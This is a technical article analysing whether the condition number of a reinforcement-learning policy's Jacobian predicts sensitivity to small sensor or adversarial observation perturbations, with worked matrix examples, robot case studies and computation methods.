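# The condition number of a policy network's Jacobian and sensitivity to small observation perturbations

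## Policies, small observation errors and the Jacobian

A policy network is a neural network that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Engineers use such networks to control walking robots, video-game players and experimental driving systems. The observations usually come from sensors, whose errors can change the action. When the errors are small enough, their effect can be estimated from the network's Jacobian, which is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian's condition number, κ, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Roughly, κ compares how far the action moves under the errors that affect it most and under errors of the same size that affect it least. In 2019 and 2020, a few researchers tried using it as a possible sign of brittleness in reinforcement-learning agents.

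### A robot with 48 inputs and 12 outputs

The Unitree Go1 is a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy network to make it walk. In training, the network receives 48 numbers fifty times a second and returns 12, one for each joint. Software multiplies each output by 0.2 and adds the result to the joint's angle in a normal standing pose to get the joint's target angle. A simple motor controller then produces the torque to move the joint towards that angle.

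The list of inputs is nearly standard. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives the same 48 entries for five quadrupeds, and *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same readings plus 108 measurements of terrain height. Both teams added noise to the readings during training so that the policy would tolerate the errors of real sensors.

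| Observation group | Entries | Noise, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz | Noise, Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity of the body | 3 | 0.02 | ±0.01 m/s |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 | 0.01 | ±0.2 rad/s |
| Direction of gravity | 3 | 0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Commanded velocity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint positions | 12 | 0.05 | ±0.01 rad |
| Joint velocities | 12 | 0.1 | ±1.5 rad/s |
| Previous action | 12 | 0 | not listed |

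The policy's rule for turning 48 numbers into 12 is learned through reinforcement learning. A simulated robot acts, a reward function scores every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … Dowdy and Chagas Vaz rewarded the robot for matching the commanded velocity and lifting its feet, and penalised it for hitting joint limits or scraping its calves. Their γ was 0.99, so at fifty steps a second a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one. Robustness experiments mostly report the undiscounted total reward per episode, which is low if the robot falls over early.

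The Go1's actions are continuous, meaning a joint target can take any value in a range. Such policies are often Gaussian during training: the network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the algorithm samples the action around it. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) studied policies of this kind on Boston Dynamics' Spot and other robots. They differentiated the centre and left out the sampling. With the Go1's inputs and outputs, this gives a Jacobian with 12 rows and 48 columns.

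The actions in an Atari game are discrete button presses. In one common design, the network scores every button and the program presses the one with the highest score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that a perturbation then either changes the choice or leaves it alone. The derivative of the choice is zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for measuring sensitivity, so for discrete actions one has to take the Jacobian of the scores instead.

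### What counts as a small observation perturbation

An observation perturbation is a small change to the policy's input that leaves the true state of the world unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS and hits a wall because the reading is wrong. In their formal model, the policy acts on a perturbed observation while the environment evolves from the true state, and the perturbed observation must lie within a fixed set around that state. In their experiments, this set is a box in which each entry of the observation differs from its true value by at most ε.

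An observation perturbation changes the policy network's input but not the robot's physical state, whereas a shove changes the state itself. Rudin and colleagues added noise to their simulated robots' observations and also shoved the robots every ten seconds. A shoved robot is moving sideways and needs a different action to stay up, but a sensor error doesn't change which action is right. Both can put the same 48 numbers into the network, so training cannot simply remove all response to small changes. Some papers use the word "perturbation" for both. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) groups sensor noise with moved objects and accumulated execution errors. The mathematics is the same in either case, but the paper's robustness results cover the wider class.

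Some observation perturbations are random noise, which imitates measurement error and requires no knowledge of the policy. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested two driving policies with random perturbations drawn from a sphere of radius 0.05. One policy's action never changed by more than 0.15, while the other's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. The gain is the size of the output change divided by that of the perturbation, so an action change of 0.15 from a perturbation of length 0.05 is a gain of 3.

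The other source is an adversary who chooses perturbations to do harm. These perturbations can do far more harm than random ones. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, trained simulated walkers by behaviour cloning, in which a network copies an expert's recorded actions. They then perturbed the observations at a noise level of 0.03, first at random and then with a second network trained to change the policy's actions as much as possible.

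| Simulated robot | Reward, no noise | Random noise | Chosen perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 4378 | 4370 | 1394 |
| Humanoid | 5399 | 5244 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 3340 | 2087 | 889 |

Random noise barely affected the first two, but the one-legged Hopper lost over a third of its reward to it. Rewards also varied widely. For Walker2D under chosen perturbations, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Policies with discrete actions can fail completely. When Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel of the game Pong by at most 1/255 of its range, an ordinary agent's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

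### The first-order approximation

Write x for the observation, f(x) for the network's output and δ for the perturbation. Then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian at x. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with observation entry j. For the Go1 each row belongs to a joint and each column to a reading, 576 rates in all, and they take new values as the robot moves.

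The approximation improves as δ shrinks. For a network with smooth activation functions, such as the Go1 network, the error falls with the square of the perturbation's length, so halving δ reduces the error to about a quarter. When δ is large, the slopes change appreciably between x and x + δ, and the Jacobian at x no longer accurately describes how the output changes between those points.

Many policies instead use ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u and so have a sharp corner at zero. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes how a ReLU network divides the space of observations into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. Within a region, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The formula above is therefore exact if the perturbed observation stays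 in the same region, but it can be badly wrong if the perturbation crosses a border. For example, the single-unit network f(x) = max(0, x) has a Jacobian of 0 at x = −0.01, so the formula predicts no change for any δ. That is correct for δ = 0.005, but δ = 0.03 raises the output from 0 to 0.02.

Cohan and colleagues also counted the borders that simulated robots cross as they move, and found that the count was roughly proportional to the number of units in the network. Each Jacobian of a larger ReLU policy should therefore be exact over a shorter range, although the slope may change only slightly at each border.

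Whether a perturbation is small also depends on the units. In the second noise column of the first table, noise of ±0.01 rad on twelve joint positions gives a perturbation with a typical length of 0.02, while ±1.5 rad/s on twelve joint velocities gives one of 3, which is 150 times longer. But the two lengths are in different units, and nothing about the robot makes those units comparable. One remedy, used by Tommaselli and colleagues, is to multiply each column of J by the standard deviation of its reading, so that a step of one unit means a typical variation of that reading. Rescaling the columns changes the singular values, so a κ reported without its units is hard to interpret.

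### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

With three observation entries, all perturbations of a fixed length form a sphere. Multiplying by J turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, stretched along some directions and squeezed along others. Each singular value is the factor by which J scales perturbations along one input direction, and equals the half-length of one of the ellipsoid's axes divided by the sphere's radius. These input directions are perpendicular to each other. To first order, the largest singular value is the highest gain any perturbation can have.

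A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a policy has three observation entries and two outputs, and its Jacobian at some observation is

A = [[10, 0, 0], [0, 0.1, 0]].

The first output changes ten units per unit of the first entry. The second output changes a tenth of a unit per unit of the second entry. The third entry affects neither. Three perturbations of length 0.01 give:

| Perturbation δ | Action change Aδ | Length of the change | Gain |
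|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 10 |
| (0, 0.01, 0) | (0, 0.001) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 0.01) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The singular values are 10 and 0.1, so κ = 100. Because the policy has only two outputs, the ellipsoid is a filled ellipse with semi-axes of 0.1 and 0.001.

The picture also explains part of the gap between random and chosen perturbations. An adversary who wants to move the action as far as possible will aim along the long axis. Random noise spreads over all n input directions, one per observation entry, so on average only 1/n of its squared length falls along any one of them. If one singular value dominates, the typical gain under random noise is therefore about σ₁/√n, where σ₁ is the largest singular value. That is about a quarter of the worst case for Walker2D, which has 17 observation entries, and about a nineteenth for Humanoid, which has 376. The gap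 also arises because an adversary can push in the same harmful direction at step after step, while independent noise partly cancels.

### The directions that do nothing

The third direction in the example spans the null space of A, the set of perturbations with no first-order effect on the output. Every policy with more inputs than outputs has such perturbations. A perturbation leaves the Go1's action unchanged to first order if it satisfies twelve linear equations, one per joint, in 48 unknowns, so there are at least 36 independent directions with no first-order effect. Christie and colleagues state that with n inputs and m outputs, the null space has dimension at least n − m, and exactly n − m when no output's response is a linear combination of the others'. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz put noise on only 33 of the 48 entries, and perturbations confined to those entries still have at least 21 such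 directions.

These directions are usually combinations of changes in sensor readings, such as slightly more tilt with slightly less knee speed, whose effects on every joint target cancel. They rarely correspond to a single sensor that the robot could do without. The directions change with the observation, and a large enough step along one can still change the action.

Because of the null space, the smallest gain over all 48 directions is zero, and using it as the denominator would make κ infinite for every such policy. The usual convention is to use the smallest of the m singular values of an m-row Jacobian, which gives κ = 100 for A. Even with this convention, the denominator is zero if one differentiates the action probabilities of a discrete policy, because they always sum to 1 and no perturbation can raise them all together. The scores from which the network computes the probabilities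 do not have this built-in zero.

A large κ means the ellipsoid is long and thin, so the policy responds mostly to errors in a few directions. An error in one of those directions, whether it occurs by chance or is chosen by an adversary, changes the policy's output far more than the average error would. But a large κ may not mean the policy is brittle, because a competent controller also needs to respond more to some changes than to others. Christie and colleagues describe a robot arm learning to close a coffee machine with a banana nearby, where the arm's actions should depend on the machine's position but not the banana's.

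## How the condition number bears on sensitivity, and where the link breaks

For a policy network, it is mostly wrong to treat a large condition number κ as a warning that small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. Multiplying all of a policy's outputs by 100 makes every observation error move the action a hundred times as far, but κ stays the same. The warning interpretation appears in many machine-learning papers, and *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding* (2025) applies it to the weight matrices inside a network. It comes from numerical analysis, where it is right for some problems, such as solving a system of linear equations.

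Part of the confusion comes from the name, which covers at least three different quantities.

### Three quantities called the condition number

Alan Turing was the first to use the phrase "condition number", according to *On the Condition of Numerical Problems and the Numbers that Measure It*. In the late 1940s, he and, independently, von Neumann and Goldstine were studying how errors affect the solution of linear equations. John Rice developed a general theory in 1966, in which a condition number is the worst factor by which a problem magnifies a small error in its data. The factor depends on how one measures the errors.

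*A Course on Numerical Linear Algebra*, Bilman's course notes following the standard textbook by Trefethen and Bau, derives the two main versions of the condition number. The absolute condition number is the worst-case ratio of the length of the output change to the length of the input change. For a differentiable function it equals ‖J‖, the largest singular value σ₁ of the Jacobian. The relative condition number is the largest relative output change per unit of relative input change, and equals ‖J‖‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. Neither formula contains the smallest singular value, σ_m, which appears only in the matrix condition number κ = σ₁/σ_m. That ratio is computed from the matrix alone, without using x or f(x).

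The three can differ widely even for a linear policy. Take f(x) = Ax, where A is the example from the previous section, with singular values 10 and 0.1:

| Quantity | Formula | At x = (1, 0, 0) | At x = (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute condition number | σ₁ | 10 | 10 |
| Relative condition number | σ₁‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ | 1 | 100 |
| κ | σ₁/σ_m | 100 | 100 |

The relative condition number is higher at (0, 1, 0) because the output there has length only 0.1, so a given change in it is a larger percentage.

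Numerical analysts usually prefer the relative condition number because, as Bilman explains, computer arithmetic rounds each number by a roughly fixed percentage of its size. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023), Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues prefer it for neural networks too, because data and outputs can have any scale. This is less convincing for a robot. Rudin and colleagues simulated joint sensors with errors of up to 0.01 rad at any joint angle, and the effect of an error in a joint target depends on its size in radians, not its percentage of the target, so the absolute condition number fits better.

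*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) sets out componentwise versions of the condition number, which compare the error in each entry with the size of that entry. They avoid the problem of mixed units, since a 1% error is comparable in radians and in metres per second. But they allow for no sensor error when a joint is at exactly zero degrees.

Nick Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) explains that κ is, "more correctly", the condition number with respect to inversion. If a square matrix changes by a small relative amount ε, its inverse can change by a relative amount of up to about κε. Inverting a policy would mean working out the observation from the action, which a robot never has to do. Higham also notes that 1/κ is the relative distance from the matrix to the nearest singular one. This also holds for a matrix with more columns than rows, if "singular"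 means that some output direction does not respond to any input. Replacing the 0.1 in A with 0 makes it singular in this sense. That changes a matrix of norm 10 by 0.1, or 1%, which equals 1/κ because κ is 100. A large κ therefore shows that the policy is close to having an output direction that does not respond to the observation.

Papers use "condition number" for different quantities, so readers have to check which one a paper means. In *Average-Case Perturbations and Smooth Condition Numbers*, Armentano (2008) uses κ for the quantity called σ₁ here. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) studied networks that generate images and took the condition number of JᵀJ, which is κ². In reinforcement learning, Parsa, Zare Moayedi and colleagues (2023) started from the relative condition number in *Where2Start*, but applied it to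 the predicted return and differentiated with respect to the policy's weights. They then dropped the factor for the size of the state. The result measures how much the predicted return would change if training adjusted the weights, not how much the action changes when a sensor is wrong.

### The two-sided bound

There is a setting in which κ does limit the effect of input errors. Suppose a policy is linear, f(x) = Wx, with as many outputs as inputs, and W is invertible. A perturbation δ changes the output by Wδ. Multiplying by W stretches every vector by a factor between σ_m and σ₁, so

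σ_m‖δ‖ ≤ ‖Wδ‖ ≤ σ₁‖δ‖ and σ_m‖x‖ ≤ ‖Wx‖ ≤ σ₁‖x‖.

The relative output change is ‖Wδ‖/‖Wx‖. To get an upper limit, take the largest possible numerator and the smallest possible denominator. For a lower limit, do the reverse. This gives

(1/κ) · ‖δ‖/‖x‖ ≤ ‖Wδ‖/‖Wx‖ ≤ κ · ‖δ‖/‖x‖.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, apply this bound to the weight matrices of image classifiers. The matrix W = [[10, 0], [0, 0.1]], which is A without its column of zeros, reaches both limits:

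| x | δ | Output Wx | Length of output change | Relative input change | Relative output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1% | 100% |
| (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.01) | (10, 0) | 0.001 | 1% | 0.01% |

The top two rows have the same perturbation and the same output change of 0.1. The relative change is a hundred times larger in the top row only because the original output was a hundred times smaller. The smallest singular value enters the bound because it limits how small the output can be. It does not affect how far the worst perturbation moves the output.

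### Why the bound fails for a real policy

Real policies usually have more inputs than outputs, and then neither half of the bound holds. The lower half fails because a perturbation in the null space does not change the output, however large 1/κ is. The upper half fails when the observation itself lies near the null space. For example, suppose A sends x = (0, 0.01, 1) to (0, 0.001). The perturbation (0.01, 0, 0) is 1% of the length of x, but it changes the output by 0.1, which is 100 times the output's original length. The relative change is therefore 10,000 times larger in the output than in the input, although κ is only 100. This factor grows without limit as x moves closer to the third axis.

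Savostianova and colleagues define the condition number of a whole network as the largest relative condition number over all inputs, and state that for f(x) = Ax this equals the condition number of A. This is true if A is square and invertible, but if A has more columns than rows, the largest value is infinite. Bilman's notes extend the bound to rectangular matrices only if they have full rank and at least as many rows as columns. The Go1 policy's Jacobian has 12 rows and 48 columns, so it does not meet this condition. Its observations probably don't often lie very close to the Jacobian's null space, since a vector pointing in a random direction would have about a quarter of its squared length outside that space. However, κ does not bound the relative condition number at observations that do lie close to it.

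Biases, the constants a network adds at each layer, cause a separate problem. With a bias, even a square linear policy becomes f(x) = Wx + b. The perturbation δ still changes the output by Wδ, but the relative condition number compares that change with an output that now depends on b. With the W above, x = (1, 0) and b = (−10, 0), the output is zero, so the relative condition number is infinite. If b = (90, 0), the output has length 100 and the relative condition number is 0.1. In both cases κ is 100 and a given δ changes the output by the same amount.

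This can easily happen on a robot. In the Go1's software, an output of zero means the joint's normal standing angle. A policy that keeps the robot standing still in its normal pose therefore has an output near zero and a huge relative condition number. If the engineers had measured the joint angles from some other position, the same behaviour would have had a moderate condition number. Feng and colleagues suggest absorbing the bias into the matrix by adding b as an extra column and a constant 1 to the input. But this turns a square matrix into one with more columns than rows, which brings back the null-space problem.

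The bound also assumes that the same matrix produces the output from x and acts on δ. In a nonlinear policy, J acts on δ, but f(x) can be far from Jx. For example, suppose an output is tanh(5x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. At x₂ = 1 the output is 0.9999, but its slope times x₂ is 0.0009. *On measures of ill-conditioning for nonlinear equations* (1976) defines a condition number for nonlinear functions that depends on the region of inputs. It becomes the condition number of the derivative only as the region shrinks to a point. A policy therefore has a separate κ at every observation, and averaging κ over many observations doesn't restore the bound.

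### Four Jacobians

Four small Jacobians show that κ doesn't work on its own even as a rough guide to sensitivity. They are A, B = 7.07·[I 0], C = 0.01·A and D = 10·[I 0], where [I 0] is the matrix that keeps the first two observation entries and drops the third. The table compares them for perturbations of length 0.01. Its last column is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average, over perturbations in random directions.

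| Jacobian | Singular values | κ | Worst-case output change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.058 |
| B | 7.07 and 7.07 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.1 and 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.00058 |
| D | 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.082 |

C has the same κ as A but is a hundred times less sensitive. D has the lowest possible κ, but its worst case is as bad as A's, and random noise affects D more than A. Ranking the four policies by κ would put C among the brittle ones and D among the safe ones.

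Matrices like A and C can come from the same policy. Because the Go1's software scales the network's outputs by 0.2, the Jacobian of the joint targets has singular values a fifth as large as those of the Jacobian of the raw outputs, but the same κ. This makes κ convenient for comparing networks that scale their outputs differently, but whether the robot falls over depends on the joint angles, which the scaling does affect.

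Odena and colleagues describe the average condition number as "a first-order approximation of sensitivity", but C shows that this is too strong. They acknowledge that their best justification for choosing it was that it had predicted the quality of their generated images during exploratory analysis. That may be a good reason to study the average condition number, but it doesn't make it a measure of sensitivity.

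A policy that controls only a steering angle has a Jacobian with one row and therefore one singular value, so κ is 1 at every observation where the slope isn't zero, however sensitive the policy is. The same sensor error might turn the wheel by a thousandth of a degree under one such policy and by 90 degrees under another.

### What unevenness adds when the overall size is fixed

Matrices A and B in the table have nearly the same root-mean-square change, but A's worst-case change is 41% larger. κ is informative here because the two matrices have almost equal Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm, written ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If this norm is fixed, making the singular values less equal increases the largest one.

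The possible increase has a limit. The largest of m squared singular values is at least their average and at most their sum, so

‖J‖_F/√m ≤ σ₁ ≤ ‖J‖_F.

The lower end corresponds to κ = 1, and the upper end to a Jacobian that responds to perturbations in only one direction. From the lower end to the upper, κ goes from 1 to infinity, while the worst-case gain grows only by a factor of √m, which is 1.41 for two outputs and about 3.5 for the Go1's twelve.

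Most of the growth in σ₁ can happen while κ is still small. With two outputs and a Frobenius norm of 10, σ₁ is 7.07 when κ = 1, 8.94 when κ = 2 and 9.95 when κ = 10. Raising κ from 10 to a million adds only about half a percent to σ₁. Two policies with two outputs and this Frobenius norm would therefore have almost the same worst-case sensitivity even if their condition numbers were 500 and 50,000.

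With more outputs, κ doesn't determine how uneven the singular values are as a group. Suppose eleven of the Go1's twelve singular values are equal and the last is a thousandth as large. Then κ = 1,000, but the worst-case gain is only 4% higher than for twelve equal values with the same Frobenius norm. If instead one singular value is large and the other eleven are a thousandth of it, κ is again 1,000, but the worst-case gain is about 3.5 times that of the equal-value case. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the largest singular value by the median one to judge explanations of a network's outputs. This ratio would also distinguish the two Jacobians, since it is 1 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Like κ, however, it ignores the overall scale.

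Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found the same issue of scale in the weight matrices of classifiers. They wanted to relate a matrix's unevenness to a Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on the gain over a whole region of inputs. Rescaling the weights can change the gain but not the unevenness, so the two cannot be related directly. Their bound is therefore the product of an unevenness term and the Frobenius norm.

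They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units to recognise handwritten digits, rescaling the first weight matrix after every training step to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. They penalised the sum of the singular values so that a few would dominate. The stronger the penalty, the lower the network's accuracy under attack and the more closely the attacks aligned with the dominant directions. This is good evidence that unevenness can matter on its own. But at a fixed Frobenius norm, unevenness can raise the largest of 400 singular values by a factor of up to √400 = 20, compared with only 3.5 for a policy with twelve outputs.

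Another of their experiments looked for universal adversarial examples, where one fixed perturbation fools the network on many different inputs. Raising the Frobenius norm made the network more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones, while concentrating the weights in a few rows made it more vulnerable to both. An attacker who can reuse one perturbation doesn't have to compute a new one for each observation, which would be an advantage against a policy that acts fifty times a second. The κ of a policy's Jacobian may not reveal this weakness, since κ at one observation doesn't show whether the sensitive direction is the same at the next.

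### Random and worst-case perturbations

Much of the gap between random and chosen perturbations would remain even if κ were 1.

To see this, take a perturbation of length r pointing in a uniformly random direction. On average, r²/n of its squared length falls along each of J's n perpendicular input directions. The Jacobian multiplies each of these shares by the corresponding σᵢ², or by zero in the null space. Adding up gives an average squared output change of

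r²(σ₁² + … + σ_m²)/n = r²‖J‖_F²/n.

The root-mean-square gain is therefore ‖J‖_F/√n, a result that Armentano proves for a large class of computational problems. The same average applies if every entry of the observation is off by exactly ε, with a random sign. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses that version in a proof about image classifiers. Dividing the worst-case gain by the root-mean-square gain gives

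σ₁√n/‖J‖_F.

Since ‖J‖_F is at most √m·σ₁, this ratio is at least √(n/m), with equality when all the singular values are the same. Since ‖J‖_F is at least σ₁, the ratio is at most √n. For some typical policies the limits are:

| Policy | Inputs n | Outputs m | Ratio if κ = 1 | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Unitree Go1 | 48 | 12 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
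| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| Image of 84 × 84 pixels, six buttons | 7,056 | 6 | 34 | 84 |

For the image policy, a perturbation chosen to move the scores as far as possible moves them at least 34 times as far as a typical random one of the same length. Unevenness among the singular values can increase this ratio by a factor of at most √6, or about 2.4. Having thousands of inputs and a handful of outputs can therefore explain why tiny changes to the pixels ruin a game-playing agent's performance while random noise of the same size barely affects it. This gap is not evidence that the agent's Jacobian is ill-conditioned.

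Of Wu and colleagues' three robots, random noise hurt Hopper most. This also fits the table, since Hopper is the robot for which chosen perturbations can have the least advantage over random ones. The match may be a coincidence, because a one-legged robot is also easier to knock off balance.

These figures assume equal noise in every observation entry. For unequal noise, the ratio depends on how much of the noise lies in the sensitive directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the ratio for a linear classifier with weights w. If the noise has covariance Σ and a total variance of 1, random noise must be larger than the best attack by a factor of about ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ to change the classification. With equal noise in all entries, this factor is √n, which matches the formula above for one output. It can be far larger if the noise falls mostly on entries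 with weights near zero. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's training setup, 15 of the 48 entries had no noise, so a policy could be very sensitive to those entries without its response to the noise showing it.

How much the worst case matters depends on where the errors come from. *Wilkinson's bus* (Lotz and Noferini, 2019) takes its title from a remark about worst-case rounding errors attributed to the numerical analyst James Wilkinson: "Anyone that unlucky has already been run over by a bus." In his experience, the errors that could ruin a standard calculation almost never occurred by chance. The same may be true of a robot's sensor noise, but an adversary can choose the worst perturbation deliberately. The Frobenius norm is the relevant measure for noise, and σ₁ is the relevant measure for an adversary. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) makes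 the related point that penalizing the Frobenius norm during training controls the worst direction only indirectly.

### When κ rises because the policy stops responding

κ is a poor guide to sensitivity because it leaves out the Jacobian's scale. It can also rise while sensitivity stays the same or falls, if its denominator shrinks enough.

This happens naturally in policies that apply tanh to their outputs to keep each action between −1 and 1. The Jacobian of a layered network is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes, as Barsbey and colleagues write out for ReLU networks. With tanh outputs, the last diagonal matrix contains the slopes 1 − tanh²(u), where u is the input to each tanh. The slope is 1 at u = 0 and almost zero once |u| is above 3, where the output is saturated.

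Consider a policy with three observation entries and two outputs, tanh(5x₁) and tanh(5x₂). Keep x₁ at 0 and increase x₂:

| x₂ | Second output | σ₁ | σ₂ | κ | Root-mean-square gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.995 | 5 | 0.049 | 101 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 5 | 0.0009 | 5,507 | 2.9 |

As the second output approaches its limit, κ grows more than five-thousandfold, but the action doesn't become more sensitive to small observation errors. The worst-case gain stays the same, and the response to random noise falls by 29%. One motor is already pushing as hard as the policy allows, so a small sensor error makes no difference to it. The motor also stops responding to real changes that call for a correction, which may be a problem. If both outputs saturated equally, κ would stay at 1 while the gain fell towards zero.

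The University of Utah's *Lecture notes* (2019) define the condition number of a rectangular matrix as σ₁ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value. Under that definition, κ rises without limit as the second output flattens, then drops to 1 if the computer rounds that output's slope to exactly zero.

Saturation can hide fragility that κ doesn't reliably reveal. Suppose the second output is tanh(500x₂) instead, and x₂ = 0.01. The output is again 0.9999, but now a perturbation of −0.02 flips it to −0.9999. The Jacobian predicts a change of about 0.002, but the actual change is 2. At this fragile point κ is 55, a hundredth of its value at the harmless point in the last row of the table. The largest singular value is 5 at both points, so it doesn't reveal the fragility either. Only a measurement that covers the whole range of the perturbation would detect it.

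A large κ does imply high sensitivity if the smallest singular value can't fall below some minimum. Since σ₁ = κσ_m, a policy with σ_m of at least 0.5 and a κ of 100 must have a worst-case gain of at least 50. Some tasks may impose such a minimum, because a robot that has to correct every joint needs every output direction to respond noticeably to its observations. Comparing κ is therefore more reasonable between policies trained for the same task than between a walking robot and an Atari player. But one would have to check that the policies' smallest singular values are similar, and anyone who has computed those will normally have σ₁ too, which gives the worst-case gain directly.

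## Computing the condition number from the full Jacobian

Computing κ exactly for the Go1's policy takes twelve differentiation passes and one singular value decomposition of a 12 × 48 matrix, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Approximate methods are only worth using when a policy has hundreds of outputs. The choice of units, outputs and states needs more care, because each can change κ by orders of magnitude for the same policy.

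### One pass per output

Deep-learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation. It splits the network into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives with the chain rule, so the result is exact apart from rounding. The software can do this in forward or reverse mode. Forward mode starts from a perturbation direction v and carries its effect through the layers, which gives Jv. Reverse mode first runs the network on the observation and stores the intermediate values. It then starts from a set of weights u on the outputs and works back to the inputs, which gives Jᵀu.

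One reverse pass with a weight of 1 on output i and 0 on the others gives row i of J, so computing all m rows takes m passes. Forward mode gives one column per pass and needs n passes. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a pass in either mode takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends reverse mode when there are more inputs than outputs.

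| Policy | Inputs (forward passes) | Outputs (reverse passes) | Size of J in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 48 | 12 | 2.3 kB |
| Atari player | 28,224 | 18 | 2.0 MB |
| 50 actions at once | 150,542 | 700 | 422 MB |

The Atari policy takes the last four frames as input, each 84 × 84 pixels, and scores 18 combinations of joystick and button. The last row is for a hypothetical policy that outputs the next 50 actions for a 14-joint robot from its joint angles and one 224 × 224 pixel colour image.

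Twelve passes take very little computation. The smallest network that Tommaselli and colleagues trained for Spot has the same numbers of inputs and outputs as the Go1's network and about 80,000 weights, so computing its whole Jacobian takes roughly three million multiplications. They used PyTorch's jacrev function, which builds the matrix in reverse mode, on a batch of states at once. They put the network in evaluation mode, which turns off any layers that behave randomly during training.

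The extra computation is more noticeable when the Jacobian is part of the training loss. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) penalised the Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian, which made each training iteration about 1.5 times slower. They then designed a network whose only input is the motion the robot should imitate and whose output is a matrix K, which multiplies the robot's state to give the action. The Jacobian with respect to the state is then K, so computing κ requires no differentiation.

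With many outputs, memory can become a problem before computing time does. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) gives the example of a convolutional network whose Jacobians for ten samples filled 16 GB. The 700-output policy would need 42 GB for a hundred observations, so the observations would have to be processed a few at a time. If only the joint sensors are noisy, only their 14 columns are needed, and 14 forward passes compute them. The resulting matrix has 14 singular values instead of 700, and κ is the largest divided by the smallest.

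### Products with J instead of J itself

Power iteration finds σ₁ without building J. It starts from a random u and repeats two steps, which *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) writes as

v = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖, then u = Jv / ‖Jv‖.

Each step takes one pass, and ‖Jv‖ approaches σ₁. A full round multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by that direction's σᵢ², so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate. If the second-largest singular value is 90% of the largest, its component shrinks relative to the first by a factor of 0.81 per round. If the two start equal, the second takes 22 rounds to fall to 1% of the first. The estimate of σ₁ converges sooner, and with only those two components it is about 1% too low after five rounds.

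Power iteration saves nothing for the Go1, because six rounds take twelve passes, which is enough to compute the exact Jacobian. For the 700-output policy, 22 rounds take only 44 passes. The Lanczos algorithm usually needs fewer, because it combines the vectors from all the rounds, while power iteration keeps only the last one. In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) see little reason to use power iteration, since both methods spend most of their time on the same matrix-vector products.

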